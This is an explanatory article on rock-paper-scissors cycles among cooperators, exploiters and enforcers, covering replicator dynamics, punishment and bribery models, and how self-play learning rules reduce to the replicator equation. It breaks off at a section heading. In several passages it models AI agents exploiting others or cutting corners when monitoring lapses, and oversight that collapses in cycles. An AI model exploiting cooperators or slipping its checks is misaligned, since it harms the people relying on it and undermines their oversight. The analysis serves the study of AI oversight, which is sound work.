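# Rock-paper-scissors cycles among cooperative, exploitative and policing strategies in AI training

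## Cyclic dominance and the replicator equation

In cyclic dominance, each of three strategies can spread through a population of one rival but loses ground to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Cooperators, exploiters and enforcers may form such a cycle. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to help others and polices nobody. An exploiter takes that help and gives none. An enforcer cooperates with cooperators and gives up some payoff to penalize exploiters. Exploiters can spread among cooperators, and enforcers can drive exploiters back. Once few exploiters remain, cooperators can edge out enforcers because they don't give up payoff to police others. If the agents are AI systems whose behavior keeps changing in training, the three strategies could go on replacing one another, one could take over, or the mix could settle down.

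Biologists have found such cycles in lizards and bacteria. *Rock-Scissors-Paper games* (Hauert, 2005) describes one among side-blotched lizards. Males that keep a harem displace males that guard a single female, males that sneak matings displace the harem-keepers, who have too much territory to watch, and the guards displace the sneakers. In the bacterium *E. coli*, a strain that makes a poison and its antidote kills the ordinary strain. A strain that makes only the antidote outgrows the poisoner, and ordinary bacteria, which use no resources on making either, outgrow the antidote-only strain. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that all three kinds of lizard coexist, while only one type of bacteria survives. The outcome evidently depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as on which type beats which.

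### The equation

A payoff matrix is a table of what each strategy earns against each other strategy. For a symmetrical rock-paper-scissors game in which a tie earns 0, a win earns w and a loss costs l (both positive numbers), it looks like this:

| | against rock | against scissors | against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | w | −l |
| Scissors earns | −l | 0 | w |
| Paper earns | w | −l | 0 |

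Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the strategy shares, the fractions of the population that play rock, scissors and paper. They sum to 1, so every possible mix is a point in a triangle. At each corner everyone plays the same strategy, and along each edge one strategy is missing. If agents meet at random, rock's expected payoff is wx₂ − lx₃, and the other two follow the same pattern. Mathematicians write A for the payoff matrix, (Ax)ᵢ for the expected payoff of strategy i, and x·Ax for the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation is then

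dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax).

A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and shrinks when its payoff falls short. If w = 1, l = 2 and the population is split evenly between rock and scissors, rock earns 0.5 on average, scissors earns −1, and the population average is −0.25. Rock is 0.75 above the average, so its share starts to rise at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 per unit of time, and the share of scissors falls at the same rate. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) credits Taylor and Jonker with introducing the replicator equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund with naming it in 1983.

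In the replicator equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, because the equation multiplies every term by that share, xᵢ. A new strategy can appear only if an outside process, which biologists call mutation, introduces it.

The other property is that adding the same number to every entry in a column of the matrix does not change the dynamics, since it raises each strategy's payoff and the average by the same amount. The ties in the table can therefore all be set to zero without much loss of generality. Suppose cooperators earn 3 from one another and a lone exploiter among them earns 5. Subtracting 3 from the cooperator column leaves 0 and 2, and 2 is the proportional rate at which a tiny minority of exploiters would grow among cooperators. A strategy invades another if it grows when rare in a population made up almost entirely of the other. A negative entry is the rate at which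 a tiny minority would shrink. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, warns against reading such entries as gains and injuries. Each entry is the difference between what a newcomer earns and what the residents earn among themselves, so a "loser" might still be earning a good deal.

### Three outcomes

The product x₁x₂x₃ is a convenient gauge of how evenly mixed the population is. It peaks at 1/27, where the shares are equal, and falls to zero wherever a strategy is missing. Sigmund follows this product over time. Dividing the replicator equation by xᵢ gives the rate of change of ln xᵢ, which is (Ax)ᵢ − x·Ax. Summing over the three strategies gives

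d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (Ax)₁ + (Ax)₂ + (Ax)₃ − 3(x·Ax).

The three payoffs add up to w − l, because each share appears in them once with w and once with −l, and the shares sum to 1. The average payoff is (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁), since every meeting of unlike strategies hands w to one side and −l to the other. Therefore

d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (w − l)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

The long bracket equals half the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It is zero when the shares are equal and positive everywhere else inside the triangle, where the sign of w − l therefore determines the sign of the whole expression.

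If w exceeds l, the product rises to its peak. The population spirals inward to equal shares and stays there, so all three strategies coexist.

If w equals l, the product stays constant, and the population moves forever around a closed loop whose size depends only on where it started. With w = l = 1, a small loop around the centre takes 2π√3, or about 10.9, units of time. Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, show that the period grows without bound as the loop nears the edges. But Hauert notes that chance fluctuations in any finite population can push it outward until only one strategy survives.

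If l exceeds w, the product falls towards zero. The population spirals outward towards the boundary of the triangle, moving from nearly all rock to nearly all paper to nearly all scissors and back to rock. The three corners and the edges that join them form a heteroclinic cycle, a closed chain of single-strategy states with a path from each to the next. In this case the cycle attracts every starting mix except exactly equal shares. With w = 1 and l = 2, a small deviation from equal shares more than triples on each circuit.

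Losses larger than wins break up the mixture because each meeting of unlike strategies then loses more for one side than it gains for the other, so the average agent does worse in the mixture than in a population of its own kind. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a general theorem, which they credit to the mathematician E. C. Zeeman, that with ties set to zero, the mixture attracts exactly when its average payoff is positive. They also note that three strategies with a fixed payoff matrix cannot produce a limit cycle (a loop of fixed size that nearby paths approach), though a little mutation can create one, as EvoLudo's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* simulation illustrates.

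The spiralling case first appeared in the ecology literature. In *Nonlinear Aspects of Competition Between Three Species* (1975), May and Leonard studied three species that compete for the same resources and found population swings of "bounded amplitude but ever increasing cycle time". In their model, each species suffers more from one rival than from its own kind, by a factor α above 1, and less from the other, by a factor β below 1. Near a state with a single species, the successor grows at rate 1 − β and the remaining species shrinks at rate α − 1. The cycle attracts when α + β exceeds 2, which is the same condition as before, that the decline is faster than the invasion.

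### Unequal payoffs

The payoffs to cooperators, exploiters and enforcers are unlikely to be as symmetrical as those in the table. With six different numbers, the rule compares two products. At each single-strategy state, one of the absent strategies can invade and the other would die away. One product multiplies the three invasion rates together, and the other multiplies the three rates of decline. If the invasion product is larger, the three strategies settle into coexistence. If the decline product is larger, the heteroclinic cycle attracts. If the two are equal, the population circles on closed loops. Hofbauer and Sigmund express the test as the sign of the determinant of A, which equals the invasion product minus the decline product. Topaz derives the test again for a model of democratic backsliding and points out that a single inequality makes both the mixture repel and the boundary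 attract.

Only the products of the rates matter, so one fast invasion can make up for two slow ones. Suppose all three rates of decline are 1.5 and the invasion rates are 1, 1 and 4. Decline is faster than invasion at two of the three single-strategy states, but the population still settles into a mixture because the product of the invasion rates, 4, exceeds the product of the rates of decline, 1.5³, or about 3.4.

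The shares in that mixture are no longer equal, and raising a strategy's reward for winning can increase the share of the strategy that beats it instead of its own. In the game where every win is worth 1 and every loss is worth −1, doubling what rock wins from scissors leaves rock's share at one third, according to Topaz's formula for the mixed state. Scissors drops from a third to a quarter, and paper, which beats rock, rises to five twelfths. If enforcers occupy rock's place in such a cycle, rewarding them more for catching exploiters would mostly increase the number of agents that let others do the policing. Whether they do depends on how much policing lowers payoffs and whose payoffs it lowers.

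### Why each stay outlasts the one before

When the heteroclinic cycle attracts, the population spends nearly all its time near one corner or another, and each stay is longer than the last. Sorin and colleagues explain why with a short calculation for a relative of the May–Leonard model.

Suppose nearly everyone plays rock and a tiny share ε plays paper. Paper grows at rate w, so its share after time t is about ε multiplied by e^(wt), and it becomes common after a time of roughly ln(1/ε)/w. Scissors, which rock has just displaced, shrinks at rate l for that whole period, so its share falls to about ε raised to the power l/w. To displace paper, scissors must climb back from that share, which takes l/w times as long as paper's climb did. The same happens at every corner, so each stay is l/w times as long as the one before. When l exceeds w, the stays soon become much longer than the passages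 between corners, which take roughly the same time on every round.

With w = 1 and l = 2, the exponent is 2, so each takeover squares the rare strategy's share. If paper starts at 1%, the stays are as follows.

| Dominant strategy | Next in line | Its share as the stay begins | Length of the stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 10⁻² | 4.6 |
| Paper | Scissors | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 |
| Scissors | Rock | 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 |
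| Rock | Paper | 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 |

Each stay is twice as long as the one before, so a full circuit multiplies the stay at any given corner by eight. If the payoffs differ between strategies, the factor varies from corner to corner. Gaunersdorfer (1991), in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*, proves that the factor for each stay is the rate at which the strategy now invading declined during the previous stay, divided by the rate at which it invades during this one.

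Sigmund compares this pattern to "long periods of quasi-rest followed by abrupt upheavals". An observer who watched the fourth stay would see a population that was more than 99% rock for about 30 units of time, nearly as long as the three previous stays together, and this would look like convergence. The timing of the next upheaval is also hard to forecast. Had paper started at 2% instead of 1%, the first stay would have lasted 3.9 units instead of 4.6, but the difference would have grown with each stay, and the fourth would have ended about ten units earlier. Gaunersdorfer observes that populations with nearly identical starting points drift far out of phase, so it is difficult to predict which corner one of them will be near at some distant time.

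The equation also permits shares that no real population can have. In a population of a million agents, a share of 10⁻⁸ is a hundredth of an agent, so in practice nobody plays the strategy, and the cycle stops unless something reintroduces that strategy.

### Averages over time

The population's long-run average is predictable in two of the three regimes. When the population settles into a mixture, the average is that mixture. When it circles on a closed loop, the average is the mixture at the centre of the loop, however wide the swings, so rock, scissors and paper each average one third in the symmetrical game.

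When the heteroclinic cycle attracts, the average never settles. With w = 1 and l = 2, as before, each stay is twice as long as the last, so a stay that has just ended accounts for about half of all the time so far. Counting earlier stays at the same corner, the strategy ending its turn has a 4/7 share of the time, the strategy before it has 2/7, and the one before that has 1/7. The next strategy then takes over for twice as long, and the average moves towards it. Gaunersdorfer proves that the running average keeps moving round the edges of a smaller triangle inside the big one, with corners given by these fractions. An agent's mean behaviour over an entire training run would therefore depend on when the run happened to stop.

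The same inner triangle appears in fictitious play, a learning model in which each player gives the best reply to the record of opponents' past play instead of gradually shifting towards strategies that have done well. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, found that the continuous version of fictitious play approaches this triangle in rock-paper-scissors. When losses are larger than wins, fictitious play produces a repeating loop of fixed size, while the replicator equation produces ever longer takeovers with the same payoff matrix. The outcome depends on how agents update as well as on the payoffs.

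### Policies, gradients and selection

The replicator equation came from biology, but it can be derived without births or deaths. Topaz gives two such derivations. In the first, each member of a population occasionally compares itself with another member chosen at random and, if the other is doing better, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i. In the second, a single learner becomes more likely to repeat a choice the higher the payoff from that choice has been. If the learner plays often and adjusts a little at a time, its choice probabilities follow the same equation, and xᵢ is the probability that it picks strategy i.

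AI training has a rough counterpart to each. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an AI agent chooses actions from what it observes. Policies are often partly random, so an agent might cooperate with probability 0.7 and exploit with probability 0.3 in the same situation. A strategy's share can then mean the probability that a single policy assigns to it.

Policy gradient trains a policy by changing its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, to make better-rewarded actions more likely. The agent acts and receives a reward. An algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would have made those actions more or less probable, and moves all the parameters a short step whose size and direction depend on the reward.

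In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents change as it does. Exploiting brings a high reward while the copies still cooperate and a low one once they have learned to exploit too. The replicator equation describes this kind of situation, where a strategy's success depends on the share of agents using each strategy.

Selection works on whole agents. A developer trains many of them, scores them by their results against one another, copies the better ones, sometimes with small random changes, and discards the rest. This process is close to the copying model, and policy gradient in self-play is close to the single-learner model. Neither match is exact, because selection usually proceeds in separate rounds among a modest number of agents, and a gradient step changes many of a network's behaviours at once.

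## When cooperators, exploiters and enforcers form a cycle

In a cycle of cooperators, exploiters and enforcers, each of the three invasions depends on different payoffs.

Exploiters have to invade cooperators. They nearly always can, since nobody in a population of cooperators makes exploitation costly.

Enforcers have to invade a population of exploiters while enforcers are still rare, which is much harder. A lone enforcer meets almost nobody except exploiters and loses some payoff each time it penalizes one. Its penalties hardly lower the exploiters' average payoff, because most of them never meet it. It can spread only if it gets a higher payoff from meeting exploiters than they get from meeting one another. Catching an exploiter must therefore bring the enforcer a net gain, whether from a bounty, the exploiter's confiscated gains or a bribe.

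To complete the cycle, cooperators have to invade enforcers, so enforcement must lower enforcers' payoff even when nobody exploits. Topaz points out that a loss incurred only during confrontations is not enough, because it disappears along with the exploiters, and enforcers then earn exactly what cooperators earn. An ongoing burden, such as monitoring, remains. Game theorists call cooperators who avoid this burden second-order free riders, because they contribute their share to cooperation but leave the policing to others.

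The following payoffs, chosen for illustration, meet all three conditions.

| | against cooperator | against exploiter | against enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Exploiter earns | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Enforcer earns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Two cooperators earn 2 each. An enforcer that meets a cooperator or another enforcer also earns 2, but loses 0.5 of it to monitoring. An exploiter takes 3 from a cooperator but loses 2 when it meets an enforcer, and the enforcer gains 1. Researchers can estimate the corresponding nine payoffs for trained AI agents by playing them against one another.

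Comparing each newcomer's payoff with what the residents earn among themselves gives the rates at which rare strategies grow or shrink.

| Nearly everyone is | Growing when rare | Shrinking when rare |
|---|---|---|
| a cooperator | exploiters, at rate 1 | enforcers, at rate 0.5 |
| an exploiter | enforcers, at rate 1 | cooperators, at rate 1 |
| an enforcer | cooperators, at rate 0.5 | exploiters, at rate 3.5 |

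The product of the invasion rates is 0.5, and the product of the decline rates is 1.75. Because the decline product is larger, the heteroclinic cycle is attracting, and each circuit eventually takes 3.5 times as long as the one before.

### When a condition fails

If exploiters could not invade cooperators, say because they earned 1.5 from them instead of 3, cooperators would take over. The other two conditions depend mostly on the enforcers' payoffs. Changing only the bottom row of the matrix gives four more outcomes.

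| Enforcer earns against cooperator, exploiter, enforcer | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 | Exploiters take over |
| 2.5, 1, 2.5 | Enforcers take over |
| 2.5, −1, 2.5 | Enforcers or exploiters take over, depending on the starting mix |
| 2, 1, 2 | Cooperators and enforcers drift, with outbreaks of exploitation |

In the top row, enforcers lose as much to exploiters as cooperators do, and they also lose payoff by monitoring. They therefore do worse than cooperators in every mix of strategies and die out, and exploiters then displace the cooperators. In the next row, a subsidy exceeds the payoff lost to monitoring, so cooperators cannot invade enforcers. If enforcers receive that subsidy but lose payoff when they catch exploiters, there are two stable states, because neither exploiters nor enforcers can spread when rare in a population of the other.

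In the bottom row, enforcing no longer lowers an enforcer's payoff when there are no exploiters, so enforcers and cooperators then earn the same and only chance changes their shares. If cooperators happen to drift above 80% of the population, exploiters can spread again. Enforcers then do better than cooperators until the exploiters are gone, and the drift resumes.

Drift is more dangerous when enforcers also gain nothing from catching exploiters. Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund (2004), in *The Dynamics of Public Goods*, studied this case in a public goods game, in which group members may pay into a common pool that is multiplied and divided equally among them all. In one of their examples, five players can each contribute 4, the pool is multiplied by 1.5, and a punisher pays 1 to take 2 from each player who did not contribute. Exploiters cannot invade as long as punishers make up at least 35%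 of an otherwise cooperative population. But nothing keeps the punishers' share that high, since they and the other contributors earn the same when nobody exploits. Random shocks eventually push it below 35% and exploiters take over. Punishers cannot recover once they are rare, because they lose 1 on every exploiter they penalize.

The same paper adds a small role for reputation. Contributors sometimes learn that nobody else in their group punishes, and those who learn this occasionally keep their money. Punishers now earn slightly more than other contributors, so the drift stops. The population ends up as either all punishers or all exploiters, depending on its starting mix.

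### Penalties, rewards and monitoring

In the worked example, the cycle would no longer be attracting if the penalty were milder. If an exploiter earned 1 from meeting an enforcer instead of losing 2, exploiters would still decline among enforcers, who earn 1.5 from one another, but at a rate of 0.5 instead of 3.5. The product of the decline rates would then be 0.25, less than the invasion rates' product of 0.5, and all three strategies would settle into coexistence. The behavior changes when exploiters decline among enforcers at a rate of exactly 1.

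A harsh penalty destabilizes the mixture by making exploiters too rare. After cooperators have replaced most of the enforcers, exploiters take a long time to recover, and the remaining enforcers meanwhile keep dwindling. By the time exploiters are common again, hardly any enforcers are left to stop them. With the original payoffs, each period of cooperation eventually lasts 3.5 times as long as the period of enforcement before it, and the period of exploitation that follows lasts half as long as the period of cooperation.

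A harsher penalty for exploiters does not lower their share of the mixture in which all three strategies earn the same. That share depends on how much cooperators earn relative to enforcers, and neither is penalized. An enforcer earns 0.5 less than a cooperator from each meeting with a cooperator or an enforcer, and 2 more from each meeting with an exploiter. These differences cancel when exploiters make up 20% of the population, however much an exploiter loses when caught. Other changes to the payoffs do affect that share.

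| Payoffs | Cooperators | Exploiters | Enforcers | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | repels |
| Exploiter earns 1 against an enforcer, not −2 | 30% | 20% | 50% | attracts |
| Enforcer earns 4 from a catch, not 1 | 71% | 9% | 20% | attracts |
| Monitoring costs 0.1, not 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 20% | repels |

Rewarding enforcers more for each catch makes the mixture stable and more than halves the exploiters' share. Making monitoring less resource-intensive lowers that share even further but leaves the mixture unstable. Cooperators then invade enforcers more slowly, but enforcers also decline more slowly among cooperators, and the two effects cancel in the comparison of products. The conclusion that harsher penalties destabilize the mixture also assumes that nothing else changes. If the enforcers kept what they took from exploiters, a harsher penalty would also increase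 their reward, which could outweigh the destabilizing effect.

A model of corrupt policing behaves similarly. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) studies a public goods game in which enforcers pay a fixed amount G into a punishment fund, whether or not anyone exploits. Some exploiters offer bribes and some enforcers accept them, and this income lets enforcers spread when they are rare. Let k be the probability that a meeting between an exploiter and an enforcer ends in a bribe, B the fine if it does not, h the exploiter's loss from a bribe and b the enforcer's gain. On average, an exploiter loses (1 − k)B + kh for each enforcer in the group, and an enforcer gains kb for each exploiter.

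When the three strategies form a cycle, the population approaches the heteroclinic cycle if the exploiter's loss is larger than the enforcer's gain, and each strategy then takes over in turn for longer and longer. If the gain is larger, the strategies coexist, and if the two are equal, the population moves around closed loops. Raising the fine can therefore turn coexistence into ever longer takeovers. In groups of N players, the exploiters' share in the three-strategy mixture is G/(k(N − 1)b), which does not depend on the fine. For example, the share is 25% in groups of five with a fund payment of G = 0.5 and a probability k = 0.5 of a bribe worth b = 1.

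Liu and colleagues let h and b differ, but a bribe normally costs the briber exactly what the enforcer receives. In that case, the exploiter's loss exceeds the enforcer's gain whenever enforcers sometimes levy fines, and the mixture is never stable. Coexistence requires a payment worth more to the enforcer than it costs the exploiter. That would be unusual for a bribe but natural for a bounty from a third party, such as a developer who rewards an AI agent for reporting another agent's misconduct.

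### How rare enforcers gain a foothold

Without bounties or bribes, rare enforcers need another way to spread among exploiters. Letting agents stay out of the game is one possibility.

Hauert and colleagues show that cooperators, exploiters and abstainers form a cycle even without enforcers in the optional public goods game, where players who abstain receive a small fixed income. Exploiters spread among cooperators, and abstainers spread once exploiters have left little in the common pool. When most players abstain, the remaining groups are small. If each contribution is tripled and only two people share it, a contributor gets back 1.5 times its contribution, so cooperation becomes profitable again. If the multiplier is above 2, the shares of the three strategies in the population follow closed loops. At 2 or below, cooperation rises briefly after a random shock, and then the population returns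 to universal abstention.

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested this cycle on 280 students in groups of 14. For the first seven rounds, the experimenters displayed false results that made one strategy look dominant. In the eighth round, students most often chose the strategy predicted to come next, abstaining after apparent exploitation, cooperating after apparent abstention and exploiting after apparent cooperation. Over the next 50 rounds, when students saw genuine results, the leading strategy changed in the predicted order more often than in the reverse order. The experiment is good evidence that people can drive such a cycle by responding to one another, but it had no enforcers, so it does not show that policing would produce one.

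*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) added enforcers to the optional game. Abstention helps enforcers because it makes groups smaller, so they have fewer exploiters to punish and lose less of their own payoff doing so. In a simulated population of 100 with rare mutations, enforcers were in control 72% of the time and exploiters only 5%. When participation was compulsory, exploiters were in control almost all the time.

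Enforcers in this model lose no payoff when there is nobody to punish, so cooperators replace them only by drift. A single cooperator among 99 enforcers has a 1% chance of taking over, the same as if the choice of strategy made no difference. Penalizing cooperators for failing to punish, a natural remedy for second-order free riding, had little effect. When mutations are rare, cooperators, exploiters and enforcers are seldom present together, and cooperators reveal that they won't punish only when there is someone to punish. Penalizing abstainers reduced the enforcers' time in control to 40%.

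Chance can also help enforcers become established. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose between cooperation and defection over several rounds, and defection earns a higher score in any single round. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's previous move. It acts as an enforcer because it cooperates with cooperators and stops helping exploiters. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied tit-for-tat alongside players who always cooperate and players who always defect, and slightly lowered tit-for-tat's score to reflect the effort of keeping track. In finite populations with mutation, they found a cycle from defection to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

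This happens even though rare tit-for-tat players do worse than defectors. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose also that tit-for-tat players lose 1 point per game for keeping track of their opponent's moves. Two defectors get 10 points each over the game, while a tit-for-tat player gets 8 against a defector. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only once they make up about 12% of the population, when they meet each other often enough to make up for these losses. The replicator equation has no random events, so it would never take a tiny minority to that threshold. In a small population, a few lucky copies or mutations can be enough to reach it.

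That chance depends on which mutations occur. Earlier models of reciprocity in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and punishment in public goods games had assumed that every strategy was equally likely to mutate into every other. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found less cooperation in both cases under other plausible assumptions. The same caution applies to AI training, where small changes to a neural network may turn a cooperator into an exploiter much more easily than an exploiter into an enforcer.

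The foothold problem may also depend on how a model represents punishment. In *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021), players played a public goods game and then a second game about funding punishment. Costly punishment evolved without any of the mechanisms that usually support cooperation.

The three strategies could also cycle for a different reason. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the presence of policing* (Nag Chowdhury, Kundu and colleagues, 2021) models populations that grow into empty space. Its enforcers lose as much as they take from exploiters and earn the same as cooperators when no exploiters are around, so they meet neither of the conditions for enforcers. The population can still settle into a cycle, partly because enforcers benefit most from empty space. But the order is the reverse of a policing cycle,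 with enforcers displacing cooperators, cooperators displacing exploiters and exploiters displacing enforcers. Anyone who suspects a policing cycle among AI agents would therefore need to check which strategy replaces which.

### When others punish the enforcers

The agents discussed so far undermine enforcers only by declining to help them. Other agents penalize enforcers, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Topaz cites public goods experiments with sixteen groups of participants in which antisocial punishment was widespread and, in some groups, strong enough to cancel the benefit of punishing exploiters.

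Antisocial punishment makes enforcers decline faster among agents who do not police. Suppose every cooperator in the worked example could fine enforcers 1 without lowering its own payoff. The enforcers' rate of decline among cooperators would triple, from 0.5 to 1.5. The product of the decline rates would also triple, so the heteroclinic cycle would attract even more strongly.

Topaz's model of democratic backsliding has this structure. Defenders take on some burden to confront disruptors, the politicians and citizens who break democratic norms. The rest of the public doesn't punish disruptors but penalizes defenders for causing conflict. Defenders displace disruptors, the non-punishing public displaces defenders, and disruptors displace the non-punishing public. Surveys and experiments document both the tolerance of norm-breaking and the dislike of confrontation, but Topaz notes that nobody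 has tested whether the same people display both. Nor has anyone directly tested the assumption that defenders bear a burden even when there is nothing to confront.

The cycle breaks if non-punishers can also spread when rare among disruptors, for instance because they receive favors in return for their tolerance. Disruptors and non-punishers can then coexist without defenders. Suppose defenders grow at rate 1 when rare among disruptors and decline at rate 1 when rare among non-punishers, while disruptors grow at rate 1 when rare among non-punishers. According to Topaz's formula, defenders disappear if non-punishers grow at a rate of 0.5 or more when rare among disruptors, which is half the rate at which defenders grow there. Below 0.5, all three strategies coexist.

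Most models of punishment leave out antisocial punishment, in which agents penalize those who contribute. Rand and Nowak (2011) allowed every combination of punisher and target in an optional public goods game. According to Topaz, most antisocial punishers in their model were abstainers, who protected themselves from invasion by penalizing contributors. When every strategy is allowed, punishment can stop benefiting cooperation, although the cycling can persist. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, also started from every possible strategy. They found that agents can come to punish exploiters in a coordinated way, but that antisocial and opportunistic behavior limits how long this coordination lasts. A three-strategy cycle therefore describes AI agents well only if their training does not also produce agents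 that attack the enforcers.

### Regulators in a population of their own

In all of these models, an agent can switch between enforcing and exploiting. But factory inspectors stay inspectors even when factories are doing well, and an AI system that a developer trains only to monitor others may never compete with them for a place in the population. Enforcers of this kind only need to earn more than enforcers who neglect their duties, who are now the second-order free riders. They don't need to earn more than exploiters.

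Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modeled AI users, developers and regulators as three separate populations. Users decide whether to trust AI systems, developers whether to make them safe, and regulators whether to enforce safety rules. In one version, regulators receive a reward for catching unsafe developers. Let y be the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce the rules. With the payoffs used in the paper's simulations, and all users trusting the systems, the equations are

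dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1.5z − 0.5)

dz/dt = z(1 − z)(1 − 1.5y).

Safe development spreads when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules, and enforcement spreads when more than a third of developers are unsafe. As enforcement makes developers safer, regulators have fewer violations to catch. They then become lax, and unsafe development returns.

These equations keep the quantity y²(1 − y)z(1 − z)² constant, so the two shares move around closed loops whose size depends on where they started, as in rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses. Small loops take about 19 units of time. The swings do not grow, so they do not lead to the ever longer takeovers seen in the one-population example. Alalawi and colleagues call the result a stable limit cycle, which is incorrect because nothing pulls the population back to its old loop after a disturbance. A slight change to the equations could turn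 the loops into inward or outward spirals.

The oscillation can end if users trust AI systems only when regulators have a good reputation. Lax regulators then lose the funding that comes with adoption, so regulators gain by enforcing even when every developer is safe. In the paper's examples, that funding is worth 4, which covers an enforcement cost of 0.5 but not a cost of 5, at which enforcement breaks down.

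In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users do the checking themselves. They deal repeatedly with AI developers and choose how often to monitor them. When the cost of monitoring is low, users keep checking and all developers become safe. At a cost of 0.5 per check, against a benefit of 4 from a safe system, both populations oscillate. Users stop checking once developers are safe, developers then cut corners, and vigilant users return. At a cost of 1, users who trust without checking dominate at first, developers exploit them, and most users then abandon the technology. A low monitoring cost brings stability in this model, whereas in the one-population example it only lowered the exploiters' share.

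The timing of enforcement can also produce cycles without a population of enforcers. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (Cao, Hua and Liu, 2026) models agents who share a resource that cooperation restores and exploitation depletes. If an outside authority fines exploiters only when the resource is scarce, the fines stop as it recovers and exploitation becomes profitable again. The population can then approach a heteroclinic cycle. If the authority fines exploiters while the resource is abundant, and the fine exceeds what they gain by exploiting cooperators, full cooperation becomes stable. Universal exploitation of a depleted resource is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

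## The case that learning agents keep cycling

Several common ways of training a single agent turn into the replicator equation when each training step is small. Agents trained in these ways should therefore cycle wherever the replicator equation does. The proofs are strongest for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Policing games are not zero-sum, but part of the argument still applies to them.

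### How learning rules become the replicator equation

Multiplicative weights is one of the simplest learning rules. An agent keeps a weight for each action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of action i by e^(ηvᵢ), where vᵢ is the payoff that action i earns on average against the opponents' current behavior and η is a small step size. With three actions, the probability xᵢ becomes

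xᵢe^(ηvᵢ) / (x₁e^(ηv₁) + x₂e^(ηv₂) + x₃e^(ηv₃)).

For small η, e^(ηvᵢ) is close to 1 + ηvᵢ, and xᵢ changes by about ηxᵢ(vᵢ − v̄), where v̄ is the agent's average payoff. Dividing by η and letting η shrink to zero gives the replicator equation. The approximation is good even for modest steps. In the game where a win earns 1 point and a loss subtracts 2, suppose the agent and its opponents both split evenly between rock and scissors. One step with η = 0.1 raises the agent's probability of playing rock from 50% to 53.74%. The replicator equation gives a rate of 0.375, which over the same step would raise it to 53.75%.

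Policy gradient can also produce the replicator equation. Suppose a policy has one parameter θᵢ for each action and uses softmax, which makes the action's probability xᵢ proportional to e^(θᵢ). The expected reward then changes with θᵢ at the rate xᵢ(vᵢ − v̄). Ordinary policy gradient moves θᵢ in proportion to this rate, so it is slow to revive rare actions. Natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, rather than its parameters. It does this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, whose entries are xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on the diagonal and −xᵢxⱼ elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the list of advantages, vᵢ − v̄, gives the ordinary gradient, so the natural gradient is the list of advantages. Both θᵢ and the logarithm of xᵢ then change at the rate vᵢ − v̄, as the replicator equation requires.

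Both rules assume that the agent knows, or can estimate, what its other actions would have earned, but trial and error can be enough without this information. Sato and Crutchfield (2002), in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, cite a 1997 paper by the economists Börgers and Sarin for the link between trial-and-error learning and the replicator equation. In a simple version with payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent that takes action i and earns v raises the probability xᵢ by ηv(1 − xᵢ) and cuts every other probability by the fraction ηv. Averaged over the actions the agent might take, xᵢ changes by ηxᵢ(vᵢ − v̄). Single runs are noisy, but with small steps the noise largely averages out over a limited stretch of training.

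*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, brought the equation into deep learning by changing one line of the policy gradient algorithm. With the change, each of the network's outputs moves in proportion to its action's advantage, without also being scaled by the action's probability. In a game with a single decision, where the agent sees the payoffs of all its actions, this is the same as multiplicative weights. The modified algorithm adapted faster than ordinary policy gradient in three card games, including two small forms of poker.

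In two-player zero-sum games, this algorithm guarantees that the players' average policies over training approach an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Their current policies can keep circling that equilibrium. If a developer deploys the last policy from a training run, its position in the cycle therefore depends on when the run stopped.

### Why zero-sum learners return to where they began

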